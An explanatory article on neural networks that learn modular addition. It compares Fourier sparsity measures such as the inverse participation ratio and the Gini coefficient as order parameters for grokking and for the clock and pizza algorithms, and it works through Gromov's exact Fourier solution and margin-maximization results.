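# Fourier sparsity as an order parameter for networks that learn modular addition by different algorithms

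## Modular addition, grokking and order parameters

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers, dividing the sum by a fixed number p, and keeping the remainder. On a clock, where p = 12, three hours after 10 is 1. Neural networks can learn the operation from examples, and since 2022 researchers have used it to study how networks learn. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) calls it a canonical setting for grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but generalizes to new ones only much later. The networks that generalize represent numbers by waves of a few frequencies. This suggests using the concentration of those waves as an order parameter, a single number that distinguishes one phase from another, as magnetization does for iron.

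### The task

When p = 7, the numbers are 0 to 6 (the residues), and 5 + 4 gives 2, the remainder when 9 is divided by 7. There are 49 pairs of a first number a and a second number b, or p² in general, so the complete task fits in a table. Here is that table with 34 cells filled in for training and 15 left blank for testing.

| a \ b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
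| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | · | 4 | · | 6 |
| **1** | 1 | · | 3 | 4 | · | 6 | 0 |
| **2** | · | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | · |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | · | · | 0 | · | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | · | 6 | 0 | · | 2 | 3 |
| **5** | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | · | 3 | · |
| **6** | · | 0 | 1 | · | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) compared filling in such blanks to solving a Sudoku in *Grokking*. Unlike a human solver, the network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, and nothing in the input marks 5 as the successor of 4. It must learn any order the numbers have from the filled cells during training.

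Real experiments use larger moduli, usually primes such as 59, 97 or 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used p = 113 and trained on a random 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

### What grokking looks like

In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy came close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 optimization steps (small corrections to the network's weights). Accuracy on the held-out pairs barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up. Every nonzero residue modulo a prime is a power of one particular residue, so on the nonzero residues, division modulo 97 is subtraction modulo 96 with the symbols renamed. On those residues, the two tasks are equivalent for a network that receives only symbols.

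Modular addition shows the same pattern with a shorter delay. Nanda and colleagues trained networks that quickly fitted their training pairs but did badly on the rest, then climbed to nearly 100% test accuracy after around 10,000 passes through the training set.

The length of the delay depends heavily on the training fraction, the share of the table the network sees during training. On a related task, composing permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that near a training fraction of 25 to 30%, removing another 1% of the data increased the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, the gap between the two accuracy curves mostly closes. In a later comment on *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022), by Nanda and Lieberum, Nanda called grokking fragile because a network with slightly less data only memorizes, while one with slightly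 more generalizes immediately.

Results differ on whether grokking requires weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each training step. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or similar regularization. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, got it consistently from a simpler network using plain gradient descent and no regularization, and the million-step run described above also had no weight decay. So weight decay probably isn't necessary in general, though it speeds up grokking considerably.

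### Two kinds of network

The simpler kind has two layers of weights. Each input number becomes a one-hot vector, a list of p entries that are all 0 except for a 1 at the position of that number. A hidden neuron m adds up the weights that the two inputs select and passes the sum through a nonlinear function σ, usually the ReLU (which replaces negative values by zero) or a plain square. A second set of weights turns the outputs of all N neurons into p scores, one for each candidate answer c:

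$$\text{logit}(c) = \sum_{m=1}^{N} \xi_m[c]\;\sigma\big(u_m[a] + v_m[b]\big)$$

These scores are the logits, and the network's answer is the c with the highest one.

Experimenters encode the pair of numbers in one of two ways. Gromov concatenates the two one-hot vectors into an input of length 2p, so each neuron can have separate weights u and v for the two numbers. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) does the same with p = 97 and 256 hidden neurons. This network has about 74,500 weights for a table of 9,409 pairs, so it is not surprising that it can memorize the table.

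In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) add the two vectors instead, which forces u and v to be the same. The pairs (5, 4) and (4, 5) then produce the same input. In their grokking run, with p = 23 and 75% of the table for training, the memorizing network got every training pair right, along with the test pairs whose mirror image was in the training set, and failed completely on the others. With a random split of that size, roughly seven test pairs in ten have their mirror image in the training set, so a network can reach about 70% test accuracy without having learned to add.

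The other kind of network is the one-layer transformer, a small version of the design used in large language models. Nanda and colleagues give it the symbols a, b and an equals sign, in that order. Each symbol has an embedding, a learned vector of 128 numbers. An attention step then moves information from the positions of a and b to the position of the equals sign, in proportions that depend on the symbols. The result passes through 512 ReLU neurons and then a final matrix, which produces the logits.

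In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) added an adjustable parameter to this design, the attention rate. Attention works as usual when the rate is 1, but at 0 it is constant, with equal weight on every position, and the transformer behaves much like an ordinary network that adds its two embeddings. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained all four variants (added embeddings, concatenated embeddings, constant attention and learned attention) on the same task with p = 59.

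### Splitting a list of weights into waves

The input weights of one neuron form a list of p numbers, one per residue. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites any such list w as a constant plus a sum of cosine waves:

$$w[j] = \alpha_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{(p-1)/2} \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k j}{p} + \varphi_k\right)$$

The frequency k is the number of full cycles a wave completes as j runs once through the residues. The amplitude α_k is the wave's height, and the phase φ_k is the angle that sets where its crests fall. Both can be computed from the complex number $W_k = \sum_j w[j]\,e^{-2\pi i k j/p}$. Its length times 2/p is the amplitude, and its angle is the phase. The power at that frequency is proportional to the squared amplitude.

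The frequencies stop at (p−1)/2 because higher ones repeat lower ones. At whole-number positions j, a wave of frequency p−k takes the same values as some wave of frequency k, since $\cos(2\pi(p-k)j/p) = \cos(2\pi j - 2\pi kj/p) = \cos(2\pi kj/p)$. For p = 7, frequencies 4, 5 and 6 repeat 3, 2 and 1. For odd p, one constant plus an amplitude and a phase for each of the (p−1)/2 frequencies makes p numbers, as many as the list had. There are 56 frequencies for p = 113 and 11 for p = 23.

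For example, the seven weights 1, −0.22, −0.90, 0.62, 0.62, −0.90, −0.22 form a single wave with k = 2, amplitude 1 and phase 0, although only their symmetry is obvious by eye. Shifting the phase changes the individual weights but not the amplitudes, so the power spectrum does not depend on phase. In a network with concatenated inputs, a neuron can respond to a and b at the same frequency but with different phases, and the power spectrum of its weights will not show this difference, called the phase gap.

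### Why waves suit addition

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the task as wrapping numbers around a circle. Each residue a has the angle 2πka/p, so adding residues means adding angles. This handles the reduction mod p automatically, because p extra steps make k full turns and return to the same angle. With p = 7 and k = 1, the numbers 5 and 4 are at about 257° and 206°. These angles sum to 463°, which is 103° after a full turn, the angle of 2.

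A network can score each candidate answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which equals 1 when c is the correct residue. If p is prime, every other c scores lower for any k from 1 to p − 1. If p is not prime, wrong answers can tie with the right one. For example, with p = 12 and k = 4, the residues 0, 3, 6 and 9 share an angle. Even for prime p, the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one shrinks as p grows. The best wrong answer scores 0.62 for p = 7 and 0.998 for p = 113. Networks widen this gap by adding waves of several frequencies, which all peak at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere.

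A network that adds angles using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y needs products of sines and cosines of its two inputs. A weighted sum cannot produce these products, so they have to come from the attention step or the nonlinear neurons.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* objects to earlier theory on the grounds that showing waves can do the job doesn't explain why training finds them. Some of that theory assumes from the outset that the Fourier basis is the right one. Still, the observation that trained networks use few frequencies is solid. In the trained transformer of Nanda and colleagues, the embeddings have appreciable strength at only six of the 56 frequencies. Gromov notes that the random weights at the start of training are spread about evenly over all frequencies, while periodic weights are concentrated on a few. Several measures of sparsity, such as the inverse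 participation ratio, quantify this difference.

### Order parameters

*Quantum Heisenberg models and their probabilistic representations* (2011) defines an order parameter in statistical physics as a quantity that identifies a phase, typically because it is zero in every phase but one. The standard example is magnetization. A magnet can be modeled as a grid of small arrows (spins), each pointing up (+1) or down (−1), and its magnetization is the average of these values. In a hot magnet the spins point up or down at random, and the average is zero. Below a critical temperature most of them line up, and the average is nonzero even with no outside field.

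*More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) uses this magnet to show both main types of phase transition. In a continuous, or second-order, transition, the magnetization grows from zero without a jump as the magnet cools through its critical temperature with no external field. In a first-order transition, the magnet stays below its critical temperature while a weak external field changes from up to down, and the magnetization jumps from a positive value to a negative one as the field passes zero.

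Along with the jump, a first-order transition allows both phases to be present at once, which a continuous transition does not, according to *On Critical Temperature and Finite Size Scaling of Continuous Spin 2d Ising* (2025). Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, explain this coexistence with water vapor. Compressing the vapor raises its pressure until droplets become as favorable as gas. If all the vapor condensed at once, the pressure would collapse, so only a fraction condenses, and that fraction grows as the volume shrinks. In their theory of grokking, neurons correspond to the droplets. Some have learned the feature that solves the task while others still fluctuate around zero, a split that would not occur at a continuous transition.

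Applying this to networks requires caution, because temperature is a control parameter, a setting that can be held fixed while the system settles, and training time is not. A sharp rise along a training curve therefore differs from a sharp rise across many finished runs as the training fraction varies. Rubin and colleagues accordingly treat grokking as an equilibrium effect, driven by sample size, noise or network width.

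The other caution, which Kadanoff stresses, is that a finite system has no phase transition in the strict sense. Its curves get steeper as it grows, but a true jump occurs only in the infinite limit. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticize the grokking literature on this basis for often treating a steep curve from a single run as a phase transition. They varied both p, as the system's size, and the training fraction, as its control parameter. Their results favor a phase transition over a smooth crossover, but whether it is first-order or continuous remains open.

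### Two transitions to keep apart

The transition discussed so far is from memorizing to generalizing. It shows up in test accuracy, and a Fourier measure can also detect it because the spectrum goes from spread out to concentrated.

Zhong and colleagues described a different kind of change, between two algorithms for modular addition. The clock algorithm adds the two angles by multiplication, so its logits depend only on a + b − c. The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle and uses the direction of the result, so its logits also depend on a − b. Increasing the attention rate moved their networks from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at a higher attention rate. Zhong and colleagues call the transition representational because accuracy is perfect both before and after it.

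Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that networks with constant attention and networks with learned attention build equivalent representations and use the same algorithm. If so, there would be no boundary between algorithms for an order parameter to mark. Either way, both kinds of network place the residues on circles at a few frequencies, so a measure of Fourier concentration may well not distinguish them.

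Can the same measure of Fourier concentration serve as an order parameter for both networks that use the clock algorithm and networks that use the pizza algorithm? Which differences between these networks does it miss?

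## What the sparsity measures count

Researchers have measured the concentration of a Fourier spectrum in several ways, and the published values are hard to compare. Every measure starts by dividing the power at each frequency from 1 to n = (p−1)/2 by the total power over those frequencies, which gives shares s₁ to sₙ that add up to 1. It then turns these shares into one number. Researchers normally leave out the constant part of the weights (frequency 0) because it isn't a wave.

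### The measures

The simplest measure is the key-frequency count, the number of frequencies whose share of the power is above some threshold. In the transformer trained by Nanda and colleagues, six frequencies stand out so clearly in the embedding that the count hardly depends on the exact threshold. Only five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) matter in later parts of the network. These five are its key frequencies, so a count based on the embedding alone would be one too high. Nanda and colleagues confirmed the five by deleting one frequency at a time from the logits. The loss rose significantly for each of the five and did not rise for any other.

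Spectra without such a clear gap need a numerical threshold. The examples below use 5% of the total power. At p = 113, this is nearly three times the 1/56 share that each frequency would have if the power were spread evenly.

Another measure fixes the number of frequencies and adds up their power. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) reports the share of the power held by the top five. One can also fix the share and count the fewest frequencies that hold it. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) does this for 90% and 99% of the power.

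Gromov brought the inverse participation ratio to this task from the physics of localization, which studies how far a particle's wave spreads through a disordered material. In terms of shares of power it is

$$\text{IPR} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} s_k^2$$

Gromov's definition allows exponents other than 2, but 2 is the usual choice. If m frequencies have equal shares and the rest have none, the IPR is m × (1/m)² = 1/m. Its reciprocal, the participation ratio, is then m, so it works as an effective number of frequencies.

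The Gini coefficient comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. Nanda and colleagues took it from Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, who define it on a list sorted from smallest to largest, here written s₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ s₍ₙ₎:

$$G = 1 - \frac{2}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} s_{(k)}\left(n - k + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

For m equal frequencies out of n, this gives 1 − m/n. The maximum is therefore 1 − 1/n, or 0.98 for 56 frequencies.

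### A worked example

Suppose a network with p = 113 uses five of the 56 frequencies equally. Its IPR is 5 × 0.2² = 0.2 and its participation ratio is 5. In the Gini formula, the five nonzero shares come last in the sorted list, with weights of 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. These add up to 12.5, so the coefficient is 1 − (2/56) × 0.2 × 12.5 = 1 − 5/56, or about 0.91.

If the same five frequencies instead have shares of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the IPR rises to 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.32, and the participation ratio falls to 3.1. For comparison, the table also includes two other spectra, the average for a list of random weights and a perfectly even spread.

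| Spectrum (p = 113) | Count above 5% | Top-five share | Fewest for 90% | IPR | Participation ratio | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal frequencies | 5 | 100% | 5 | 0.20 | 5 | 0.91 |
| Five unequal frequencies | 5 | 100% | 4 | 0.32 | 3.1 | 0.94 |
| One random list of weights | about 3 | 30% | about 33 | 0.035 | about 29 | 0.49 |
| All 56 equal | 0 | 9% | 51 | 0.018 | 56 | 0 |

The count and the top-five share are the same for the two five-frequency spectra, although one frequency holds half the power in the second. The participation ratio is lower for the second, but this doesn't mean the network could do without two of its frequencies, since a weak wave may still separate the right answer from a close competitor. The Gini coefficient barely changes, because the 51 silent frequencies dominate it in both cases.

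The measures also respond at different stages. If training removes frequencies one at a time at a steady pace, and the remaining ones keep equal shares, the Gini coefficient rises in a straight line from 0 to 0.98. The IPR stays below 0.1 until only ten frequencies are left, and about half of its total rise comes when the number falls from two to one. Hurley and Rickard found the same behavior with lists of zeros and ones. As the proportion of zeros grew, the measure they call κ₄, which is the IPR written in terms of amplitudes, hardly changed until the list was nearly as sparse as possible. So when the IPR is used as an order parameter, a sharp rise in it doesn't by itself indicate a sharp change in the network.

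### What random weights score

Most of these measures are not zero for random weights, which complicates their use as order parameters. If the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution, the power at each frequency is the sum of the squared cosine and sine parts, which follows an exponential distribution. Some frequencies get several times the average power by chance, and many get very little. The expected IPR is 2/(n+1), which for p = 113 is about 2/56, or twice the value for an even spread. The Gini coefficient is about 0.5.

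The count performs worst here. A random list has an average of 3.3 frequencies above the 5% threshold, fewer than the five in the example's trained network. Raising the threshold to 10% lowers the random average to about 0.2, but then the three weakest frequencies of the unequal spectrum are right at the threshold.

Summing power over many random neurons averages out the chance differences between frequencies. For a random embedding with 128 dimensions, the Gini coefficient of the combined power is about 0.05. Nanda and colleagues compute the coefficient from norms, the square roots of the combined power, which halves it to about 0.025. For a single random list, switching from power to amplitude lowers the Gini coefficient from about 0.5 to 0.29. Untrained weights can therefore have a starting value near 0.5 or near zero, depending on how it is computed.

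### One wave, three values

Even a perfect cosine wave has no single IPR. A wave with phase φ is a mixture of a pure cosine and a pure sine:

$$\cos(\theta + \varphi) = \cos\varphi\,\cos\theta - \sin\varphi\,\sin\theta$$

If one adds the power of the two parts, as the shares above do, all the power is at one frequency and the IPR is 1. The complex Fourier transform instead lists frequencies k and p−k separately. A real wave has equal peaks at both, so its IPR is ¼ + ¼ = ½. A third convention treats the sine and cosine parts as separate entries, with shares sin²φ and cos²φ. The IPR is then

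$$\cos^4\varphi + \sin^4\varphi = \frac{3 + \cos 4\varphi}{4}$$

which varies between ½ and 1 depending on the phase, with a mean of ¾ if all phases are equally common. That is an awkward property, because shifting a wave along the residues doesn't make it any less of a wave.

| Convention (p = 113) | IPR of a pure cosine wave | IPR of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sine and cosine power added | 1 | 0.035 |
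| Complex transform | ½ | 0.018 |
| Sine and cosine kept apart | ½ to 1, mean ¾ | 0.026 |

Mehendale and Chopra use the complex transform with p = 97, so they give ½ for a neuron tuned to a single frequency, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 for weights without structure. *To grok or not to grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) gives a range of 1/p to 1, which is correct for lists in general. But in the complex transform with an odd p, real weights reach 1 only if they are constant and so contain no wave.

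The convention also changes what an IPR value means. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) found mean IPRs of 0.43 in networks that had grokked and 0.53 in networks that had learned without a delay. They took values around ½ to mean that each neuron mostly handles the sine and cosine of one frequency. In the complex transform, a pure wave scores ½, so these values would indicate nearly perfect periodicity. If the sine and cosine power at each frequency were added together, ½ would instead suggest two equally strong frequencies per neuron. Because 0.53 is slightly above the pure-wave score in the complex transform, a constant component or separate sine and cosine terms probably contributed to it.

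The Gini coefficient is much less sensitive to this choice. Listing every frequency twice, as the complex transform does, does not change it, and counting sine and cosine separately changes the value for a pure wave by less than 0.01.

The top frequencies can also include frequency 0, which is a constant rather than a wave. In Manir and Rupa's transformer, trained with p = 97, the top five frequencies hold 98.5% of the embedding's power, but one of them is frequency 0, so at most four are waves. In their two multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, networks without attention), the top five don't include frequency 0 and hold about 75% of the power. The remaining quarter isn't necessarily noise, since a network with only seven equally strong frequencies would have 71% of its power in the top five.

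The measures also depend on the shape of the wave. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* reports that ReLU networks learn input weights close to square waves, which switch between two values. A square wave contains weaker waves at 3, 5, 7 and so on times its basic frequency, with 1/9, 1/25, 1/49 and so on of the main wave's power. Although a neuron with square-wave weights has a single basic frequency, its IPR is about 2/3, even with sine and cosine power added, and the 5% threshold counts two frequencies.

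### One neuron or the whole layer

The choice with the largest effect is whether to compute the spectrum for each neuron or for a whole layer. Gromov computes an IPR for each neuron and averages over the layer. Nanda and colleagues combine the whole embedding matrix into one spectrum and take its Gini coefficient.

The results can differ widely, as they do for a network trained by He and colleagues. It has 512 hidden neurons and uses p = 23, which gives 11 frequencies. After the network is trained on the full addition table, each neuron's weights follow a cosine wave of a single frequency, and the neurons together cover all 11. The table gives the values for random weights and for an idealized version of the trained network in which the 11 frequencies have equal power.

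| Spectrum (p = 23) | IPR | Gini | Top-five share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trained neuron | 1 | 0.91 | 100% |
| Trained layer, combined | 0.09 | 0 | 45% |
| One random neuron | 0.17 | 0.45 | 79% |
| Random layer, combined | 0.09 | 0.02 | 47% |

In a network that has solved the task, each neuron is as sparse as possible, but the layer's combined spectrum is not sparse at all. It looks the same as the combined spectrum of a network that hasn't started to learn, and both have a lower IPR than the spectrum of a single random neuron. The last column also shows that a top-five share means little when there are only 11 frequencies.

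A layer is at most as sparse as its neurons are on average, weighted by each neuron's power. This is because the layer's shares are the same weighted average of its neurons' shares, and averaging can't raise the IPR, the Gini coefficient or the top-five share. The gap between the layer's sparsity and the neurons' average reflects how much the neurons differ in which frequencies they use.

Mehendale and Chopra found a contrast of this kind between two architectures that both generalize, each with p = 97 and 48 frequencies. In an MLP whose hidden neurons receive the two one-hot vectors directly, an average of 45.2 frequencies are needed to hold 99% of the first layer's power. In the embedding of a transformer, 4.2 frequencies hold 90%. The different cutoffs exaggerate the gap, but most of it is real, because power spread evenly over all 48 frequencies would need 44 of them to reach 90%.

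They attribute the gap to architecture, but knowing that a network is an MLP isn't enough to predict which result it will give. Manir and Rupa's MLPs first pass the numbers through a learned embedding, and about 75% of the power in that embedding is at five frequencies. The embedding may well matter as much as attention does.

A per-neuron measure makes more sense for hidden layers, and a measure of the combined spectrum makes more sense for embeddings. The nonlinearity acts on each hidden neuron separately, so a neuron's own spectrum describes something the network computes. Rotating the dimensions of an embedding, however, doesn't change any output if the next matrix undoes the rotation. The rotation mixes the frequencies within each dimension and changes a per-dimension IPR, but it leaves the combined spectrum unchanged.

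The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied is sparse by both measures. Its embedding uses few frequencies, and in 433 of its 512 hidden neurons, a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in each neuron's output.

Averaging over neurons also loses information. For p = 113, the mean IPR is 0.52 in a network where half the neurons are pure waves and half are random, and 0.50 in one where every neuron divides its power equally between two frequencies. For this reason Doshi and colleagues plot a histogram of the neurons' IPRs, which would have two peaks for the first network and one for the second. For each neuron, they average the IPRs of the weights for a, the weights for b and the output weights, while Mehendale and Chopra use only the weights for a.

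### Which properties should a measure have?

Hurley and Rickard tested 15 measures of sparsity for six properties, four of which come from the economics of inequality. They named most of the properties after stories about money. The table below uses power in place of wealth.

| Property | Meaning for a spectrum | Gini | IPR | Top-five share | Key-frequency count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Moving some power from a stronger to a weaker frequency lowers sparsity | yes | yes | only if the power leaves the top five | no |
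| Scaling | Multiplying all power by the same factor changes nothing | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rising Tide | Adding the same power to every frequency lowers sparsity | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cloning | Listing every frequency twice changes nothing | yes | no | no | no |
| Bill Gates | Sparsity keeps rising as one frequency gains power without limit | yes | yes | yes, until it reaches 100% | no |
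| Babies | Adding silent frequencies raises sparsity | yes | no | no | no |

The Gini coefficient was the only one of the 15 measures to have all six properties. The top-five share was not in their comparison, so its column comes from applying their definitions. Their thresholded count differs slightly from the one here. It uses an absolute threshold, so it lacks Scaling, and it counts weak entries instead of strong ones, so it has Babies.

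The IPR appears twice in their comparison under other names, and only one version has the Robin Hood property. κ₄, which is the IPR computed from amplitudes, lacks it because moving amplitude from one frequency to another also changes the total power. The version that has it is the ratio ℓ²/ℓ¹, the square root of the sum of squares, divided by the sum. This ratio equals the IPR when it is applied to power and then squared.

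Hurley and Rickard made an algebra mistake when they listed this ratio as lacking Rising Tide in their table. Adding 1 to both entries of the list (0, 1) gives (1, 2), and the ratio falls from 1 to 0.75, as Rising Tide requires. It falls for any list with unequal entries. They also list the Hoyer measure as having Rising Tide, even though for a fixed number of entries that measure is only a rescaled version of the same ratio.

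That leaves Cloning and Babies, which the IPR lacks. Both involve changing the number of frequencies, so they don't matter when comparing networks with the same p and convention. They do matter across different moduli, but having them isn't obviously an advantage. A network with five equal frequencies has a participation ratio of 5 for any of the moduli 23, 59 and 113, while its Gini coefficient rises from 0.55 to 0.83 to 0.91.

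The participation ratio is the better measure of how many frequencies a network uses, while the Gini coefficient is more useful for measuring the fraction of available frequencies it leaves unused. For a random neuron, the Gini coefficient stays near 0.5 for any p, whereas the IPR falls from 0.17 at p = 23 to 0.035 at p = 113.

### Phase

Hurley and Rickard also list two basic requirements, which all 15 measures meet. A measure must not depend on the order of the entries, and it may use only their magnitudes. These requirements are reasonable for a general measure of sparsity, but for modular addition they mean that none of these measures depends on which frequencies a network uses or on the phases of its waves.

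Because the per-neuron IPR ignores the order, it can be high for a neuron that is of little use for adding a and b. For example, a neuron could respond to a at frequency 3 and to b at frequency 5, and send its output at frequency 8. Each of its three weight lists would be a perfect wave, so the average used by Doshi and colleagues would be at its maximum, but addition requires the same frequency in all three lists.

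Ignoring phase is the more serious loss. In the ReLU networks of *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, each neuron's output phase equals the sum of its two input phases, which lets the neurons' waves reinforce one another at the correct answer. Gromov makes the same point about hand-built weights, where cosine waves of the right frequencies solve the task only if their phases satisfy this condition. Replacing every output phase in a trained network with a random one would stop the network from adding correctly, but it would not change the amplitudes or any measure in this section.

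He and colleagues therefore track phase separately from the IPR. Their neurons use the same weights for both inputs, so the output phase should be twice the input phase. They take the absolute value of the sine of the difference between the output phase and twice the input phase, and average it over all neurons. This average approaches zero as the phases line up, but it would also be zero if every output phase were exactly opposite to the correct one. It also doesn't measure the phase gap between a neuron's responses to a and to b, which is always zero when the two inputs share their weights.

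## Exact Fourier solutions and how many frequencies they need

Gromov wrote down weights that solve modular addition without any training, for a two-layer network with concatenated inputs and a square nonlinearity. The formula gives the form of each neuron's weights, but theoretical answers differ on how many different frequencies the whole network needs, from roughly log p to all (p−1)/2.

### Gromov's weights

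Each neuron has one frequency k and three phases. Its weights for a, for b and for the candidate answer c are all cosine waves of that frequency:

$$u[a]=\cos(\omega a+\varphi_1),\qquad v[b]=\cos(\omega b+\varphi_2),\qquad \xi[c]=\cos(\omega c+\varphi_3),\qquad \omega=\frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

Call the three angles A, B and C. The neuron adds its two input waves and squares the sum:

$$(\cos A+\cos B)^2 = 1+\tfrac12\cos 2A+\tfrac12\cos 2B+\cos(A+B)+\cos(A-B)$$

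The last two terms come from the product 2 cos A cos B. The term cos(A + B) contains a + b, so it carries the information the network needs. Multiplying the whole expression by the output weight cos C gives the neuron's contribution to the logit for c. That contribution is a sum of nine waves, and one of them depends on a + b − c:

$$\tfrac12\cos\big(\omega(a+b-c)+\varphi_1+\varphi_2-\varphi_3\big)$$

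This wave should peak at the right answer, where a + b − c is zero. Every neuron's wave does this if the output phase is the sum of the two input phases, φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂. The phases then cancel in the useful wave but remain in the other eight.

| Wave | Height | Phase left over |
|---|---|---|
| a + b − c | ½ | none |
| a + b + c | ½ | 2φ₁ + 2φ₂ |
| a − b − c | ½ | −2φ₂ |
| a − b + c | ½ | 2φ₁ |
| 2a − c | ¼ | φ₁ − φ₂ |
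| 2b − c | ¼ | φ₂ − φ₁ |
| 2a + c | ¼ | 3φ₁ + φ₂ |
| 2b + c | ¼ | φ₁ + 3φ₂ |
| c | 1 | φ₁ + φ₂ |

A single neuron therefore computes modular addition poorly. Its largest wave doesn't depend on a or b, so it favors the same answers for every input.

### How the waves add up

The network works because the useful waves reinforce each other across neurons. At the right answer each of them is at its peak. At a wrong answer they disagree, and over a full set of frequencies they nearly cancel:

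$$\sum_{k=1}^{(p-1)/2}\cos\frac{2\pi k d}{p}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{p-1}{2} & \text{if } d \text{ is a multiple of } p\\[2mm] -\dfrac12 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For p = 7 and the inputs 5 and 4, the right answer is 2, and each of the three frequencies contributes 1 to its score. For the neighboring answer 3, they contribute 0.62, −0.22 and −0.90, which add up to −0.5. The total is also exactly −0.5 for every other wrong answer.

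Gromov draws φ₁ and φ₂ at random for each neuron, which makes the phases of the other eight waves random too, so those waves mostly cancel. With N neurons, the useful waves add up to N/2 at the right answer, while the rest typically add up to about √N. With 400 neurons, these sums are 200 and roughly 21. The solution is approximate and becomes more accurate as the network gets wider.

Trained networks end up close to these weights. In Gromov's experiments, the difference between the output phase and the sum of the input phases clustered around zero, more tightly with AdamW than with plain gradient descent. Trained networks also reached perfect accuracy at smaller widths than the formula did, which is unsurprising because an optimizer can pick phases that cancel better than random ones.

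The square makes the algebra easy, but other nonlinearities also work. Gromov found, without proving it, that the same weights solve the task with ReLU at a greater width. He and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with p = 23 and then replaced the ReLU without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square and the fourth power, but fell to chance, about 4%, with x or x³. This happens because ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the linear half cancels when the phases are spread evenly. That leaves |x|/2, which is an even function like the square.

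### The sparsity of the exact solution

Like the trained network of He and colleagues, Gromov's solution has a single frequency in each neuron and a roughly even spectrum across the layer. When the sine and cosine power at each frequency are added together, the IPR is 1 for each neuron and, for p = 97, near 1/48 for the layer. Gromov uses each neuron's index as its frequency, so a network with at least (p−1)/2 neurons contains every frequency. Further neurons repeat the same frequencies with new phases.

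Even the per-neuron IPR depends on the task. The same construction solves a² + b² mod p with perfect accuracy if the input waves are functions of a² and b² instead of a and b. These weights look irregular when listed in order of a, and for p = 113 their IPR is about 0.03, no higher than for random weights.

Gromov's formula includes all frequencies by design, so it doesn't show that a network needs them all. When p is prime, a single frequency is enough to rank the correct answer first, which leaves open what a network gains from having more.

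### The largest margin uses every frequency

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, asked why training should lead to Fourier weights when other weights also work. In their example of such other weights, the network has two neurons for each cell of the addition table and subtracts one neuron's output from the other's. If x and y are 1 when the first and second inputs match the cell's a and b, and 0 otherwise, the difference is (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4 = xy. The pair is therefore active only when both inputs match, and it then raises the score of that cell's answer.

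This network is a lookup table. It needs 2p² neurons, or 25,538 for p = 113, and could store a table of random numbers just as well. Each of its weight lists has a single nonzero entry, which spreads its power evenly across frequencies. The network gets every sum right, but its per-neuron IPR is 1/56, about half the value for random weights.

What separates the two kinds of network is the margin, the right answer's logit minus the highest wrong logit, taken for the pair of inputs where this difference is smallest. Larger weights give a larger margin, so a fair comparison has to hold the size of the weights fixed. Morwani and colleagues measure size with what they call the L₂,₃ norm:

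$$\|\theta\|_{2,3}=\Big(\sum_{m=1}^{N}\|\theta_m\|^3\Big)^{1/3}$$

Here ‖θ_m‖ is the ordinary length of the list of all 3p weights of neuron m. For networks with squared activation and at least 4(p−1) neurons, they proved that the largest possible margin at norm 1 is

$$\gamma^*=\sqrt{\frac{2}{27}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{p}\,(p-1)}$$

In any network that reaches this margin, each active neuron has a single frequency, the same in all three weight lists, and its phases satisfy Gromov's rule. Each of the (p−1)/2 frequencies appears in at least one neuron. The lookup table's margin at the same norm is about 0.38/p², which is a sixth of the maximum for p = 71.

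An intermediate step of the proof shows why each neuron uses one frequency. Averaged over all inputs and all wrong answers, a neuron's contribution to the margin is a sum over frequencies, where each term is the product of that frequency's strengths in the three weight lists. If a neuron splits a fixed amount of power equally between two frequencies, each strength falls by a factor of √2 and each product by a factor of 2√2, so the two products add up to about 71% of what one frequency would give. With m equal frequencies, the contribution falls by a factor of √m.

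The best network uses every frequency because this keeps the wrong answers' scores equal, and only the highest of them affects the margin. As the sum above shows, equal waves of all frequencies produce these equal scores. If one frequency is missing, the wrong answers' scores vary, and the highest is closer to the right answer's score.

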